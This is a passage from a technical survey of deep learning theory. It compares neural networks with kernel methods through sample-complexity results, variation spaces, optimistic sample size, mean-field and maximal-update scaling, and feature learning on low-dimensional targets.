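With 60,000 examples, the kernel does much worse than the network, but with ten million its error is only about 3%. The comparison also favours the network because it has exactly the same form as the target.

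The targets here are simple, but the inputs are artificial because, unlike photographs, they point in uniformly random directions. A follow-up, *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), studies inputs that vary mainly within a low-dimensional subspace that also determines the labels. The high dimension then harms kernel methods much less, because the directions they respond to most strongly already match the target. When the researchers added noise to the inputs, the accuracy of the kernel methods fell rapidly, while the network's fell less. Kernels may therefore do well on one dataset and badly on another of the same nominal dimension.

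### Residual networks and computing time

A kernel designed for the problem could escape the argument from symmetry. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, prove a separation that covers every kernel, with or without rotation invariance. Their inputs have random plus and minus signs as coordinates, up to scaling. The target picks $k$ of these signs, $z_1,\dots,z_k$, and outputs the $k$ numbers

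$$z_j+\alpha\,z_1z_2\cdots z_k,\qquad j=1,\dots,k,$$

where α is small. There are about $d^k/k!$ possible products, all uncorrelated with one another, and a kernel method with $n$ examples has only $n$ degrees of freedom for each output. With far fewer than $d^k$ examples, any given kernel therefore fails to learn the product for at least 99% of the possible targets, which leaves an error above $\alpha^2$.

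The network has two hidden layers and a connection that lets the output of the first skip the second. The first layer learns the signs from the large linear part of the target, and the second learns the product from those signs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that gradient descent reaches an error near $\alpha^4$ with on the order of $d/\alpha^8$ examples. Both layers have to train at the same time, because training the first alone would leave errors that the second might be unable to correct.

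This gap in sample size is large only when $d$ is large. For $d=1000$, $k=4$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the network's guarantee requires about $10^{11}$ examples, ignoring constant factors, which is only ten times fewer than $d^k$.

A companion theorem shows that linear regression on fixed features has an error above $\alpha^2$ for 99% of the targets, even if the number of features equals the square of the network's training time. Any algorithm that handles its features one by one must therefore run for longer than that squared time to get below this error. The target suits layer-by-layer learning unusually well, because its linear part shows which coordinates to multiply. Allen-Zhu and Li draw an analogy, without measurements, between the linear part and the CIFAR-10 images that kernels already classify correctly, and between the product and the images that only networks classify correctly.

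### Accuracy on images

Allen-Zhu and Li quote CIFAR-10 accuracies of 96% for a residual network, 85% for a kernel built from random features and 77% for a neural tangent kernel. Feature learning accounts for only part of these gaps, because the models also differ in architecture and training methods.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) gives an exact algorithm for computing the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, and compares the kernel with the corresponding finite network without extras such as batch normalisation. The kernel was 6 percentage points less accurate than the finite network, but 10 points more accurate than earlier results for kernels of this kind.

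A convolutional kernel applies the same operation to every small patch of an image, and its designers build this in before training. Scrambling the pixels of all images in the same way would not change a fully connected kernel's predictions, but a convolutional kernel would lose the information about which pixels are neighbours. The $d^k$ limit for rotation-invariant kernels therefore does not apply to convolutional kernels. Good design can improve accuracy more than learning does. The convolutional kernel's 77% is far above the 52% that Zhang and colleagues obtained from a trained fully connected network, and about equal to the accuracy of their small AlexNet.

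Much of the remaining gap was due to the difficulty of computing with large kernels. A kernel method compares every pair of training examples, so five million examples give a table of 25 trillion entries. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread this computation over many graphics processors. They expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of the images and reached a test accuracy of 91.2%, then a record for a pure kernel method. The residual network, at 96%, still makes fewer than half as many errors. But they also report results competitive with the best methods of any kind on protein and small-molecule prediction, so the claim that networks beat kernels in general is too strong.

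### Learning curves

A single accuracy figure depends on the size of the training set and on how well the researchers tuned the model. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) instead measures how quickly the error falls as data are added. In many experiments the error falls roughly like $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a larger exponent $\beta$ means that the model improves faster with additional data.

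Vyas and colleagues trained three models to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a set of realistic synthetic images. The models were a convolutional network, its tangent kernel at initialisation and the kernel of the infinitely wide version. They used the same optimizer settings for all three and scaled the weights so that the models would behave identically at infinite width. They also extracted tangent kernels from networks after training them on a fixed number of examples.

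| Model | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Finite network's kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Kernel after training on 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 840 times |
| Kernel after training on 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1,300 times |

The network kept its advantage across a range of settings. Its exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the original width and 0.279 at sixteen times the original width. It stayed between 0.262 and 0.333 when the researchers changed the learning rate, and near 0.3 when they removed momentum, early stopping or the randomness of small batches.

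The kernels in the last two rows predict better than their exponents suggest because they start with features that training has already improved. The one from 64,000 examples was more accurate than the one from 16,000. But their features are then fixed, while the network keeps learning new ones as data are added. When Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel and refitted it on the network's training examples, its accuracy was very close to the network's. The change in the kernel during training therefore accounts for the network's advantage on this task.

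That change continued throughout the part of training they studied. For about the first 140 updates, half a pass through the data, the network and its initial kernel had similar errors. The errors then diverged, and the extracted kernel kept improving at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale. Earlier work had suggested that the kernel changes rapidly for a few passes and then settles down.

With the training set fixed at 4,000 examples, widening the network first reduced its error, then increased it towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. More width can therefore hurt performance when it suppresses feature learning. This result depends on using a scaling that makes training lazy at infinite width.

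The experiments cover two-class problems on small images, including a second task with house numbers. Vyas and colleagues compared each network only with its own tangent kernel and say that some other kernel might do better. They also warn that which of two models performs better can depend on the size of the dataset, which is a reason to consider kernels when data are scarce. If the fitted curves held over the whole range, reducing the training set from a million examples to a thousand would nearly halve the network's relative advantage over the infinite-width kernel, so a kernel that is slightly behind on a large dataset could be ahead on a small one.

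### Kernels that learn from the data

Some of the best results for kernels come from methods that recompute the kernel during training. Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks*, introduced recursive feature machines, which start from an ordinary kernel $K$ and learn a matrix $T$ that transforms the inputs:

$$K_T(x,x')=K(Tx,Tx').$$

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) sets out the algorithm. Fit a predictor $f$ with the current kernel, then calculate the average gradient outer product

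$$Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the input. This matrix is large in the directions in which the prediction changes most. Replace $T$ by $Q^{s/2}$, where $s>0$ is a setting, and fit again. Suppose that $s=1$ and that $Q$ has the entry 1 for the first coordinate, 0.01 for every other coordinate and zeros off the diagonal. Then $T$ shrinks every coordinate except the first by a factor of 10, and the next fit depends much less on them. The first fit has to detect some trace of the relevant directions, or there is nothing useful to amplify.

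Radhakrishnan and Beaglehole report state-of-the-art results on tabular data with these machines. They also propose that fully connected networks learn features in the same way, by strengthening the directions in $Q$. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* offers a different account, so the machines' success does not establish how networks learn features.

Because $T$ depends on the training labels, these kernels are no longer fixed. A bound has to allow for every $T$ that training might produce, so the bottleneck returns. The rotation-invariance argument also fails, since $K_T$ generally treats some directions differently from others. Recursive feature machines are good evidence that kernel methods can compete in practice, but they compete by learning features, so they do not support the theory of fixed kernels.

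In the linear case, there is some theory for the learned features themselves. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that linear recursive feature machines generalise iteratively reweighted least squares, a classical algorithm that finds solutions with few nonzero coefficients by repeatedly solving a weighted regression. Linear recursive feature machines outperformed deep linear networks on sparse regression and on filling in the missing entries of low-rank matrices.

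*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy regression with several outputs, in which a low-rank matrix generates the targets. It proves that, with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the learned feature matrix stays within order $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the one that unlimited data would give at every iteration. For $d=1000$ and a million examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.03. The proof assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions and a predictor that is linear in the input, so the result does not extend to the nonlinear kernels that did well on tabular data.

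## Function-space theory: networks as models that choose their own features

A fixed kernel cannot adapt its features to the directions that matter for a particular target. One way around this is to apply the classical complexity bounds to a larger space, in which each function can use its own small set of neurons chosen from an infinite collection. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, does this for networks with one hidden layer. His bounds improve greatly when the target depends on only a few directions, but the best function in the space may be very hard to find.

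### Two penalties on the same neurons

Take inputs of length at most 1 and ReLU neurons whose incoming vector $w$ has length at most 1 and whose added constant $b$ lies between −1 and 1. Instead of listing $W$ neurons, we can describe a network by how much output weight it gives to every possible neuron:

$$f(x)=\int \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w,x\rangle+b)\,d\mu(w,b).$$

Here μ assigns positive and negative weight to the neurons. In an ordinary network, only $W$ neurons have nonzero weight. The function depends linearly on μ, so this is a linear model with infinitely many features. How well it learns depends on how we measure the size of μ.

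Fix a probability distribution τ over the neurons, such as a uniform one, and write the weight as a density $p$ relative to τ. Many densities can produce the same function, so we take the smallest value over all of them:

$$V(f)=\inf_p\int|p|\,d\tau,\qquad H(f)=\inf_p\left(\int p^2\,d\tau\right)^{1/2}.$$

The functions with finite $V$ form the variation space, also called the Barron space because functions that satisfy a version of Barron's Fourier condition belong to it. For a finite network, $V$ is at most the path norm. The functions with finite $H$ form the space of a kernel, whose value at two inputs is the average over τ of the product of a neuron's outputs at those inputs. We get the same kernel by drawing very many hidden neurons at random, freezing them and training only the output layer with weight decay.

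Suppose τ gives equal probability to a million neurons and the target is one of them. A density that puts all the weight on that neuron equals a million there and zero elsewhere. Its average absolute value is 1, but its average square is a million, so the L2 penalty is 1,000. With a continuous range of neurons, the L2 penalty for concentrating on one of them is infinite. Bach notes that a single neuron always has $V$ of at most 1 but usually lies outside the kernel space. Every function in the kernel space has finite $V$, because an average of absolute values never exceeds the root mean square, and so $V(f)\le H(f)$.

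The earlier path-norm bound also applies here, so the functions with $V(f)\le C$ have Rademacher complexity of order $C/\sqrt n$. With $n$ training examples, at least one of these functions that fits best uses at most $n$ neurons. A kernel fit also combines $n$ functions, but the training inputs alone determine which ones. The network's neurons also depend on the labels, so in this sense the model chooses its own features.

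### A target that depends on one direction

Let $f(x)=g(\langle a,x\rangle)$, where $a$ is an unknown unit vector in $d$ dimensions and $g$ is a function of one variable with two derivatives. Taylor's formula writes $g$ as a combination of ReLUs:

$$g(t)=g(-1)+(t+1)\,g'(-1)+\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(t-b)\,g''(b)\,db.$$

Setting $t=\langle a,x\rangle$ gives a network for $f$. Apart from the constant $g(-1)$, every neuron in it points along $a$. Adding up the output weights shows that

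$$V(f)\le|g(-1)|+|g'(-1)|+\int_{-1}^{1}|g''(b)|\,db,$$

which does not depend on $d$. For the wave $g(t)=\sin(\pi t)$ the right-hand side is $5\pi$, or about 16, whether the inputs have ten coordinates or ten thousand. With 60,000 examples, $16/\sqrt n$ is about 0.07, ignoring constants.

The kernel space does not allow this network, because neurons that point exactly along $a$ have probability zero under τ. Neurons that point roughly along $a$ hardly help. In 100 dimensions, only about $7\times10^{-32}$ of all directions lie within 30 degrees of $a$, so any density that puts a total weight of 1 on them has an L2 penalty of at least $4\times10^{15}$. The wave must instead be built from neurons in all directions, which works only for very smooth functions. Bach proves that about $d/2$ bounded derivatives are enough for a function to belong to the kernel space. He also constructs functions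 of a single direction that have about $d/2$ derivatives and still lie outside it. For $d=100$, the kernel space therefore requires about 50 derivatives, while the variation space requires two.

Now suppose $g$ has only a bounded slope. Functions with $V\le C$ can approximate the target to within order $1/C$, and learning one of them from data adds an error of order $C/\sqrt n$. Choosing $C=n^{1/4}$ balances the two errors and gives a total of order $n^{-1/4}$. If the target depends on $s$ directions, the same argument gives $n^{-1/(s+3)}$, up to logarithms.

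| Directions in the target | Bound on the error | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times |
| 2 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| 5 | $n^{-1/8}$ | 256 times |
| 10 | $n^{-1/13}$ | 8,192 times |
| 100 | $n^{-1/103}$ | $10^{31}$ times |

For inputs with 100 coordinates, Bach's bound for the kernel gives the rate in the last row even when the target depends on only one direction. The bound for the variation space gives the same rate when the target depends on all 100 coordinates, so it improves on the kernel bound only when the target has suitable structure, such as dependence on a few directions.

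In his 2026 lectures, Bach adds that the constants can still depend on the dimension even though the rate does not. If each coordinate has a fixed typical size, the length of the inputs grows like $\sqrt d$, and the bound grows with it. When the target depends on a few coordinates rather than a few arbitrary directions, limiting the sum of each neuron's absolute incoming weights replaces $\sqrt d$ with a power of $\log d$. The bound can then be useful even with far more coordinates than examples.

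### Finding the neurons

To compute a good fit, Bach considers an algorithm that adds one neuron at a time. For squared error, each step looks for the neuron that correlates best with the current residuals $r_i$, the differences between the labels and the predictions:

$$\max_{w,b}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b)\right|.$$

After $t$ steps the training loss is within order $1/t$ of the best possible for the chosen limit on $V$. But each step requires solving this maximisation problem, which is NP-hard even if we accept a neuron that achieves only a constant fraction of the maximum. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a neuron for every dataset.

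The same maximum appears in the definition of Rademacher complexity, with random signs in place of the residuals. To bound the test error, we only need to estimate how large the maximum usually is, which takes a few lines, whereas to train the network we have to find the neuron that attains it.

Random sampling does not solve the problem. With $m$ random neurons and an L2 penalty, we approach the kernel's solution at a rate of $1/\sqrt m$, but an L1 penalty generally requires a number of neurons exponential in $d$, because some neuron has to be close to each useful direction. Bach also tried replacing the maximisation with easier convex problems, but these lost the good dependence on $n$. In 2014 he left open whether any polynomial-time method could keep that dependence.

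Ordinary training moves a network's neurons gradually instead of searching for the best new one. Bach's lectures cite a theorem that he and Lénaïc Chizat proved in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If the initial neurons cover all directions and the continuous-time version of gradient descent converges, it converges to a global minimum. This is consistent with the hardness result because the theorem does not limit the number of neurons or steps.

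### Deep neural variation spaces

Bach did not see a straightforward extension to deeper networks, because the neurons in the last hidden layer share the weights below them. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) construct an extension layer by layer in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*. They start with the functions $\langle w,x\rangle+b$ with bounded coefficients. The unit ball at depth 2 consists of weighted sums of ReLUs of these functions, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and the limits of such sums. The unit ball at depth $L$ is built in the same way from the unit ball at depth $L-1$. The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which we must enlarge the unit ball to include it. At depth 2 this is the variation norm, and for deeper ReLU networks it is at most the path norm.

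For ReLU networks, the unit ball has Rademacher complexity

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le 2c\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(d+1)}{n}},$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the inputs and of the first-layer coefficients. With $c=1$, 1,000 input coordinates and 60,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.030 for ten layers and 0.053 for fifty. The width does not appear at all. The metric entropy, measured with root-mean-square distances, grows at most like $(L+\ln d)/\varepsilon^2$, whereas counting weights gives an entropy that grows roughly like $W^2L^2$. The dependence on ε is nearly optimal in high dimensions. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the exponent must be at least $2d/(d+3)$, which is 1.94 for $d=100$.

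The theory also covers activation functions that change shape when we rescale their inputs, such as GELU. Their steepest slope can slightly exceed 1, and the bound includes the product of these slopes across layers. GELU's steepest slope is 1.129, which contributes a factor of about 400 at depth 50.

These bounds apply to functions of norm 1, so they look far better than the ones that multiply weight norms. For a function of norm $C$ we have to multiply the Rademacher bound by $C$, which brings back the products of weights. Doubling all ten matrices of a ReLU network without biases multiplies the norm of its function by 1,024 but the weight-decay penalty by only four. The ten-layer network of width 1,000 from the first section has a path norm above $10^{12}$ at the common random initialisation. Its function may have a much smaller norm, since another network might express it with a smaller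 path norm, but to find out we would have to search through all the networks that express it.

The unit ball excludes a famous example of the power of depth. Take a triangular bump on $[0,1]$ that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and apply it to its own output ten times. The result is a sawtooth with 1,023 corners. A deep ReLU network can produce it with three neurons per layer, while a network with one hidden layer needs about a thousand neurons. But Nakhleh and Nowak show that the sawtooth's norm is at least a million at every depth. The oscillations depend on each layer stretching its input by a factor of two. If we shrink the bump to a sixth of its height, applying it repeatedly only makes the output smaller.

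For functions of one variable, they prove that every function in the unit ball at any depth has a norm of at most 2 with a single hidden layer. Extra layers therefore add almost nothing when the norm accounts for stretching. In more dimensions, the same limit applies along every line through the origin, so no function in the unit ball can oscillate much in any direction. A second hidden layer adds some functions, such as certain pyramids, whose norm is infinite with one hidden layer. Nobody knows whether a third adds any more.

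These spaces have limited complexity partly because they assign huge norms to functions that deep networks can easily express. This helps only if trained networks have small norms, which the theorems do not establish. The bounds also rely on uniform convergence over a whole ball of functions, so Nagarajan and Kolter's linear counterexample applies to them too.

### Optimistic sample size

All of these bounds describe the worst case. *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Yaoyu Zhang, Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best case, which is the smallest number of examples that could be enough if training started next to the best possible solution.

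Suppose a model with $M$ weights produces the target $f^*$ exactly when its weights are $\theta^*$, and the labels contain no noise. Linearising the model around $\theta^*$, instead of around the random initial weights as for the neural tangent kernel, gives a linear model whose features are the $M$ derivatives of the original model's output with respect to its weights, taken at $\theta^*$. If only $k$ of these features are linearly independent, then $k$ suitable examples determine the function in this linear model, and fewer cannot. Different weights can produce $f^*$ with different values of $k$, and the smallest $k$ is the optimistic sample size.

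The simplest example starts with the three-parameter model $\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. Its derivatives are always $1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so every target requires three examples. Now replace $\theta_2$ by a product:

$$f(x;\theta)=\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2\theta_3x_2.$$

The model can express the same functions, but its derivatives are $1$, $x_1$, $\theta_3x_2$ and $\theta_2x_2$. If the target does not involve $x_2$, we can choose $\theta_2=\theta_3=0$, which makes the last two derivatives vanish, so two examples are enough. Any target that involves $x_2$ still needs three. In experiments using gradient descent from small random weights, the product model learned the targets $1$, $x_1$ and $1+x_1$ from two examples, while the linear model needed three. When $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ start near zero, their gradients are tiny, so $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ can fit the data first.

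Matrix factorisation works in a similar way. The task is to fill in a $q\times q$ matrix from some of its entries by writing it as a product of two $q\times q$ matrices. A target of rank $r$ has an optimistic sample size of $2rq-r^2$. For a $4\times4$ matrix this gives 7, 12, 15 and 16 for ranks 1 to 4, and Zhang and colleagues found that gradient descent from small initial weights needed the same numbers of entries. For a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix of rank 5, the optimistic sample size is 9,975 of the million entries. The observed entries have to be well placed, since a row with none could contain anything.

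For a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of tanh neurons and no biases, the optimistic sample size is $k(d+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of neurons that can express the target, regardless of the network's actual width. With 784 inputs, a target made of ten neurons has an optimistic sample size of 7,850, even if the trained network has 1,000 neurons and 785,000 weights. *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends part of this result to any depth. It shows that the optimistic sample size is at most the number of weights in the smallest network that can express the target, among networks with the same depth as the trained one and no wider in any layer. The bound holds because a neuron can be split into two copies with the same incoming weights, with its outgoing weight divided between them. The function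 stays the same, and the copies' derivatives only repeat those of the original neuron.

Extra connections, unlike extra neurons, can greatly increase the number of examples a network needs. For a target that applies a single $3\times3$ filter to a $28\times28$ image, a convolutional network needs 685 examples by this count. Giving each patch of the image its own filter raises the number to 6,760, and connecting every neuron to every pixel raises it to 530,660, assuming that no narrower fully connected network can express the target.

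### Whether training finds the good solution

The optimistic sample size does not measure how hard it is to find $\theta^*$. Consider a linear function of 1,000 coordinates in which only five have nonzero coefficients. If we write each coefficient as $a_j^2-b_j^2$, the optimistic sample size is five. But with five typical examples, almost any five coordinates can fit the data exactly, which leaves about $8\times10^{12}$ candidate sets. Starting next to $\theta^*$ amounts to already knowing the right set. A sixth example would rule out the wrong sets, but only for an algorithm that can search through all the candidates. From small initial weights, gradient descent on this model approximately minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients. According to compressed sensing theory, it then needs on the order of $k\log d$ examples for $k$ nonzero coefficients among $d$ coordinates, or about 35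 here, ignoring constants.

This example also weakens the theorem that linear models always need as many examples as parameters. The theorem concerns fitting the data with no preference among exact fits. An ordinary linear model can recover the same sparse target from the same number of examples if we choose the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The advantage comes from the preference for sparse solutions, which the product model gets from its training and the linear model can get from an L1 penalty.

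That preference depends on the training settings. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, matrix factorisation needed many more entries than the optimistic count when the initial weights were larger. With carefully tuned settings, tanh networks of many widths came close to their optimistic sample sizes, but this test used a small artificial target that the networks could express exactly. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues name two obstacles to a guarantee for full training. Gradient descent may get stuck before it fits the data, or it may reach one of the infinitely many exact fits that differ from the target.

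## Training-dynamics theory: how gradient descent learns features

The optimistic sample size assumes that training starts next to the best solution. To drop that assumption, we have to follow the weights from their random starting values and work out which features they learn. Using this approach, theorists have proved that gradient descent on shallow networks with simple artificial data can learn from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs. For deep networks, the approach has mostly produced predictions about training itself, which seldom include a bound on test error.

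### The mean-field limit

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, work out how neurons move when dividing their sum by $W$ instead of $\sqrt W$ prevents lazy training. Their network has one hidden layer,

$$f(x)=\frac1W\sum_{j=1}^{W}s(x;\theta_j),\qquad s(x;\theta_j)=v_j\,\sigma(\langle u_j,x\rangle+b_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ holds all the weights of neuron $j$. Its expected squared error is

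$$\mathbb E[y^2]-\frac2W\sum_j\mathbb E[y\,s(x;\theta_j)]+\frac1{W^2}\sum_{j,k}\mathbb E[s(x;\theta_j)\,s(x;\theta_k)].$$

The middle term lowers the error when a neuron's output correlates with the labels, and the last term raises it when neurons duplicate one another. Renumbering the neurons does not change the error, so the error depends only on how their weights are distributed. With many neurons, we can treat each one as a particle moving downhill on a surface whose shape depends on the average of all the others. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation. A partial differential equation that does not contain $W$ describes how the distribution changes.

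The error is a convex function of the distribution of neurons in weight space, but training can still get stuck. Gradient descent moves neurons continuously, so they cannot jump from one region to another.

Mei and colleagues assume that training uses each example only once. Every gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, so the theory describes test error directly and doesn't need uniform convergence. For bounded activation functions and labels, the equation predicts the test error to within order $e^{CT}\sqrt{d\max(1/W,\epsilon)}$, up to logarithms, where $d$ is the input dimension, $W$ is the number of neurons, $\epsilon$ is the step size, $T$ is the step size times the number of steps, and $C$ is a constant. The bound is therefore useful only when the network has many more neurons than input dimensions and, because of the exponential factor, when training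 solves the problem quickly. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) removes the dependence on dimension under suitable conditions.

One such problem has two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean but different spreads. If $d$ is large enough and $W$ is at least a constant times $d$, gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error the network can achieve, using a number of examples proportional to $d$. This number does not grow with the network's width. The same holds when the classes differ only within an unknown subspace, which the network has to find. The constants are not explicit, and Mei and colleagues describe the examples as unrealistic.

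The equation can also predict when training will fail. A network with 800 neurons, 320 input dimensions and an activation function that dips before it rises reached very different final errors when its initial weight vectors had length about 0.1 and about 0.4, and the equation matched both runs. Adding noise and weight decay to each training step guarantees a nearly optimal result in a number of steps that does not depend on the network's width, but the proof suggests that this number generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

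Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove the global-minimum theorem that Bach's lectures cite, without the noise. If a network is not optimal, giving more weight to some possible neuron would reduce the loss. A cloud of neurons that covers all directions contains neurons close to that one, and gradient descent makes them grow. The cloud keeps covering all directions during training because the neurons move continuously.

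The theorem assumes convergence and, for ReLU networks, also requires a smoother parameterization of the weights. It does not specify how many training examples are needed, so it does not bound the test error of a network trained on a finite sample. In a small experiment with a target made of four ReLU neurons, training failed with five neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

### Maximal-update scaling for deep networks

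The same division by $W$ does not work for the middle layers of a deep network. The initial weights have random signs, so the $W$ terms summed at a neuron mostly cancel, and their sum grows only like $\sqrt W$. Dividing that sum by $W$ would make the signal vanish as $W$ grows. The changes that training makes to the weights are correlated with the incoming numbers, so their effects add up in proportion to $W$. A good scaling has to keep both the initial signal and the effects of training from vanishing or blowing up as $W$ grows.

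Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, consider every scaling that sets each layer's multiplier, initial weight size and learning rate to a power of the width $W$. They keep the scalings for which the values inside the network stay bounded as $W$ grows and the output changes during training. Training then changes the activations in the last hidden layer by an amount of order $W^{-r}$, where $r\ge0$ depends on the chosen powers. In the infinite-width limit, the features change if $r=0$, and otherwise the network follows gradient descent for a fixed kernel.

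Standard initialisation falls on the kernel side because its learning rate has to shrink like $1/W$ for stability, which gives $r=\tfrac12$. Yang and Hu propose the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, which makes the last layer's initial weights about $1/W$ instead of $1/\sqrt W$ and sets the learning rates so that every layer changes as much as stability allows. With one hidden layer, this is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

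Yang and Hu calculate the limit using a method called Tensor Programs. They write training as a sequence of matrix multiplications and coordinatewise functions. At large width, the coordinates of each activation vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, and a general theorem gives each distribution from the earlier ones. The method covers any depth and any training data, but the number of training steps and the input dimension must stay fixed as the width grows. The proof that there are only two kinds of limit also assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation.

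"Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" computes the infinite-width limit of networks that learn features, for word embeddings and for image classification from a few examples per class. In both tasks, the feature-learning limit outperformed the kernel limits and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they became wider. The word vectors from the tangent kernel were essentially random.

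μP also lets engineers tune a small model and reuse its settings for a large one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review and manifesto, shows that the best learning rate for language models trained on WikiText-2 falls as width increases under the standard scaling but stays nearly constant under μP. The review adds that the theory does not fully explain this success, because it concerns infinite width and real models have widths much smaller than their dataset sizes.

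*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) describes μP in terms of spectral norms and proves that no other stable scaling in this family keeps both the weights and their updates at the right size throughout training. It also shows that each update's Frobenius norm stays within a constant factor of its spectral norm as the width grows. For a square middle layer under μP, the Frobenius distance from initialisation therefore stays bounded, while the Frobenius norm of the initial matrix grows like $\sqrt W$. This is encouraging for bounds based on distance from initialisation, though they still contain the product of spectral norms across layers.

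### Expansions beyond the linear term

The tangent kernel comes from the first term of a Taylor expansion around the initial weights, so another way to go beyond it is to keep the next term. Bai and Lee (2019), in *Beyond Linearization*, do this for a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and fixed output weights. If neuron $j$ starts at $u_j^0$ and moves by $\delta_j$, the output changes by about

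$$\frac1{\sqrt W}\sum_j v_j\,\sigma'(\langle u_j^0,x\rangle)\langle\delta_j,x\rangle+\frac1{2\sqrt W}\sum_j v_j\,\sigma''(\langle u_j^0,x\rangle)\langle\delta_j,x\rangle^2.$$

For the quadratic term to matter, the neurons must move further than in lazy training, but then the linear term can become larger still. Bai and Lee's solution is to multiply each $\delta_j$ by a random sign. The signs make the linear terms cancel and leave the quadratic terms unchanged, because the square of a sign is 1. For 10,000 neurons and inputs of length 1, the rough sizes are:

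| Movement of each neuron | Linear term | Quadratic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | up to 10 | 1 |
| 0.1, with random signs | 0.1 | 1 |

The training objective is the loss averaged over the signs, plus a penalty on how far the weights move. Any point where the gradient is zero and the curvature is not negative in any direction has a training loss close to that of the best quadratic model, so algorithms that can escape saddle points will find a good solution.

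Bai and Lee also bound the test error. In general, their bound requires as many examples as the tangent kernel's. For polynomial targets, it requires fewer by a factor of the input dimension $d$ when the inputs are spread nearly evenly over all directions. For example, if the kernel bound were $d^4$, theirs would be $d^3$. With $d=1000$, that is a billion examples instead of a trillion.

The gain comes from the square $\langle\delta_j,x\rangle^2$, which lets training choose a direction inside the feature. But the factor $\sigma''(\langle u_j^0,x\rangle)$ still depends on the random initial weights, and each neuron's movement shrinks to zero as the width grows. Yang and Hu also show that natural higher-order versions of the tangent kernel cannot be infinite-width limits of ordinary training. This is consistent with Bai and Lee's result, because their random signs change the training algorithm.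 Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida instead add finite-width corrections to the infinite-width theory, so in their account feature learning fades as networks get wider.

### Targets that depend on a few directions

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) analyses how features form when the target depends on $r$ directions in the $d$-dimensional input space. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is a polynomial of degree $p$. The network has one hidden layer, and training takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, then updates only the output weights.

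Suppose the network's output starts at zero. The first gradient step then moves a ReLU neuron with weight vector $u$ along the average of $y_i x_i$ over the examples on which it is active. If we first subtract the mean and the linear part of the labels, the leading term of this average is proportional to

$$Mu,\qquad M=\mathbb E\big[y\,(xx^\top-I)\big].$$

For the target $y=x_1x_2$, the matrix $M$ has a 1 in the two positions that pair coordinates 1 and 2 and zeros elsewhere, so $Mu=(u_2,u_1,0,\dots,0)$. The step therefore changes only the neuron's two relevant coordinates, whatever random direction it started in. Weight decay can remove the initial weights in the same step, leaving neurons that point almost entirely along the relevant directions. The output layer then has to fit a polynomial in $r$ variables instead of $d$.

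The number of examples must be large enough for the signal, $Mu$, to exceed the noise. A random unit vector has entries of about $1/\sqrt d$, so $Mu$ has about that length. Estimating the average from $n$ examples adds random noise of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is smaller than the signal once $n$ exceeds $d^2$.

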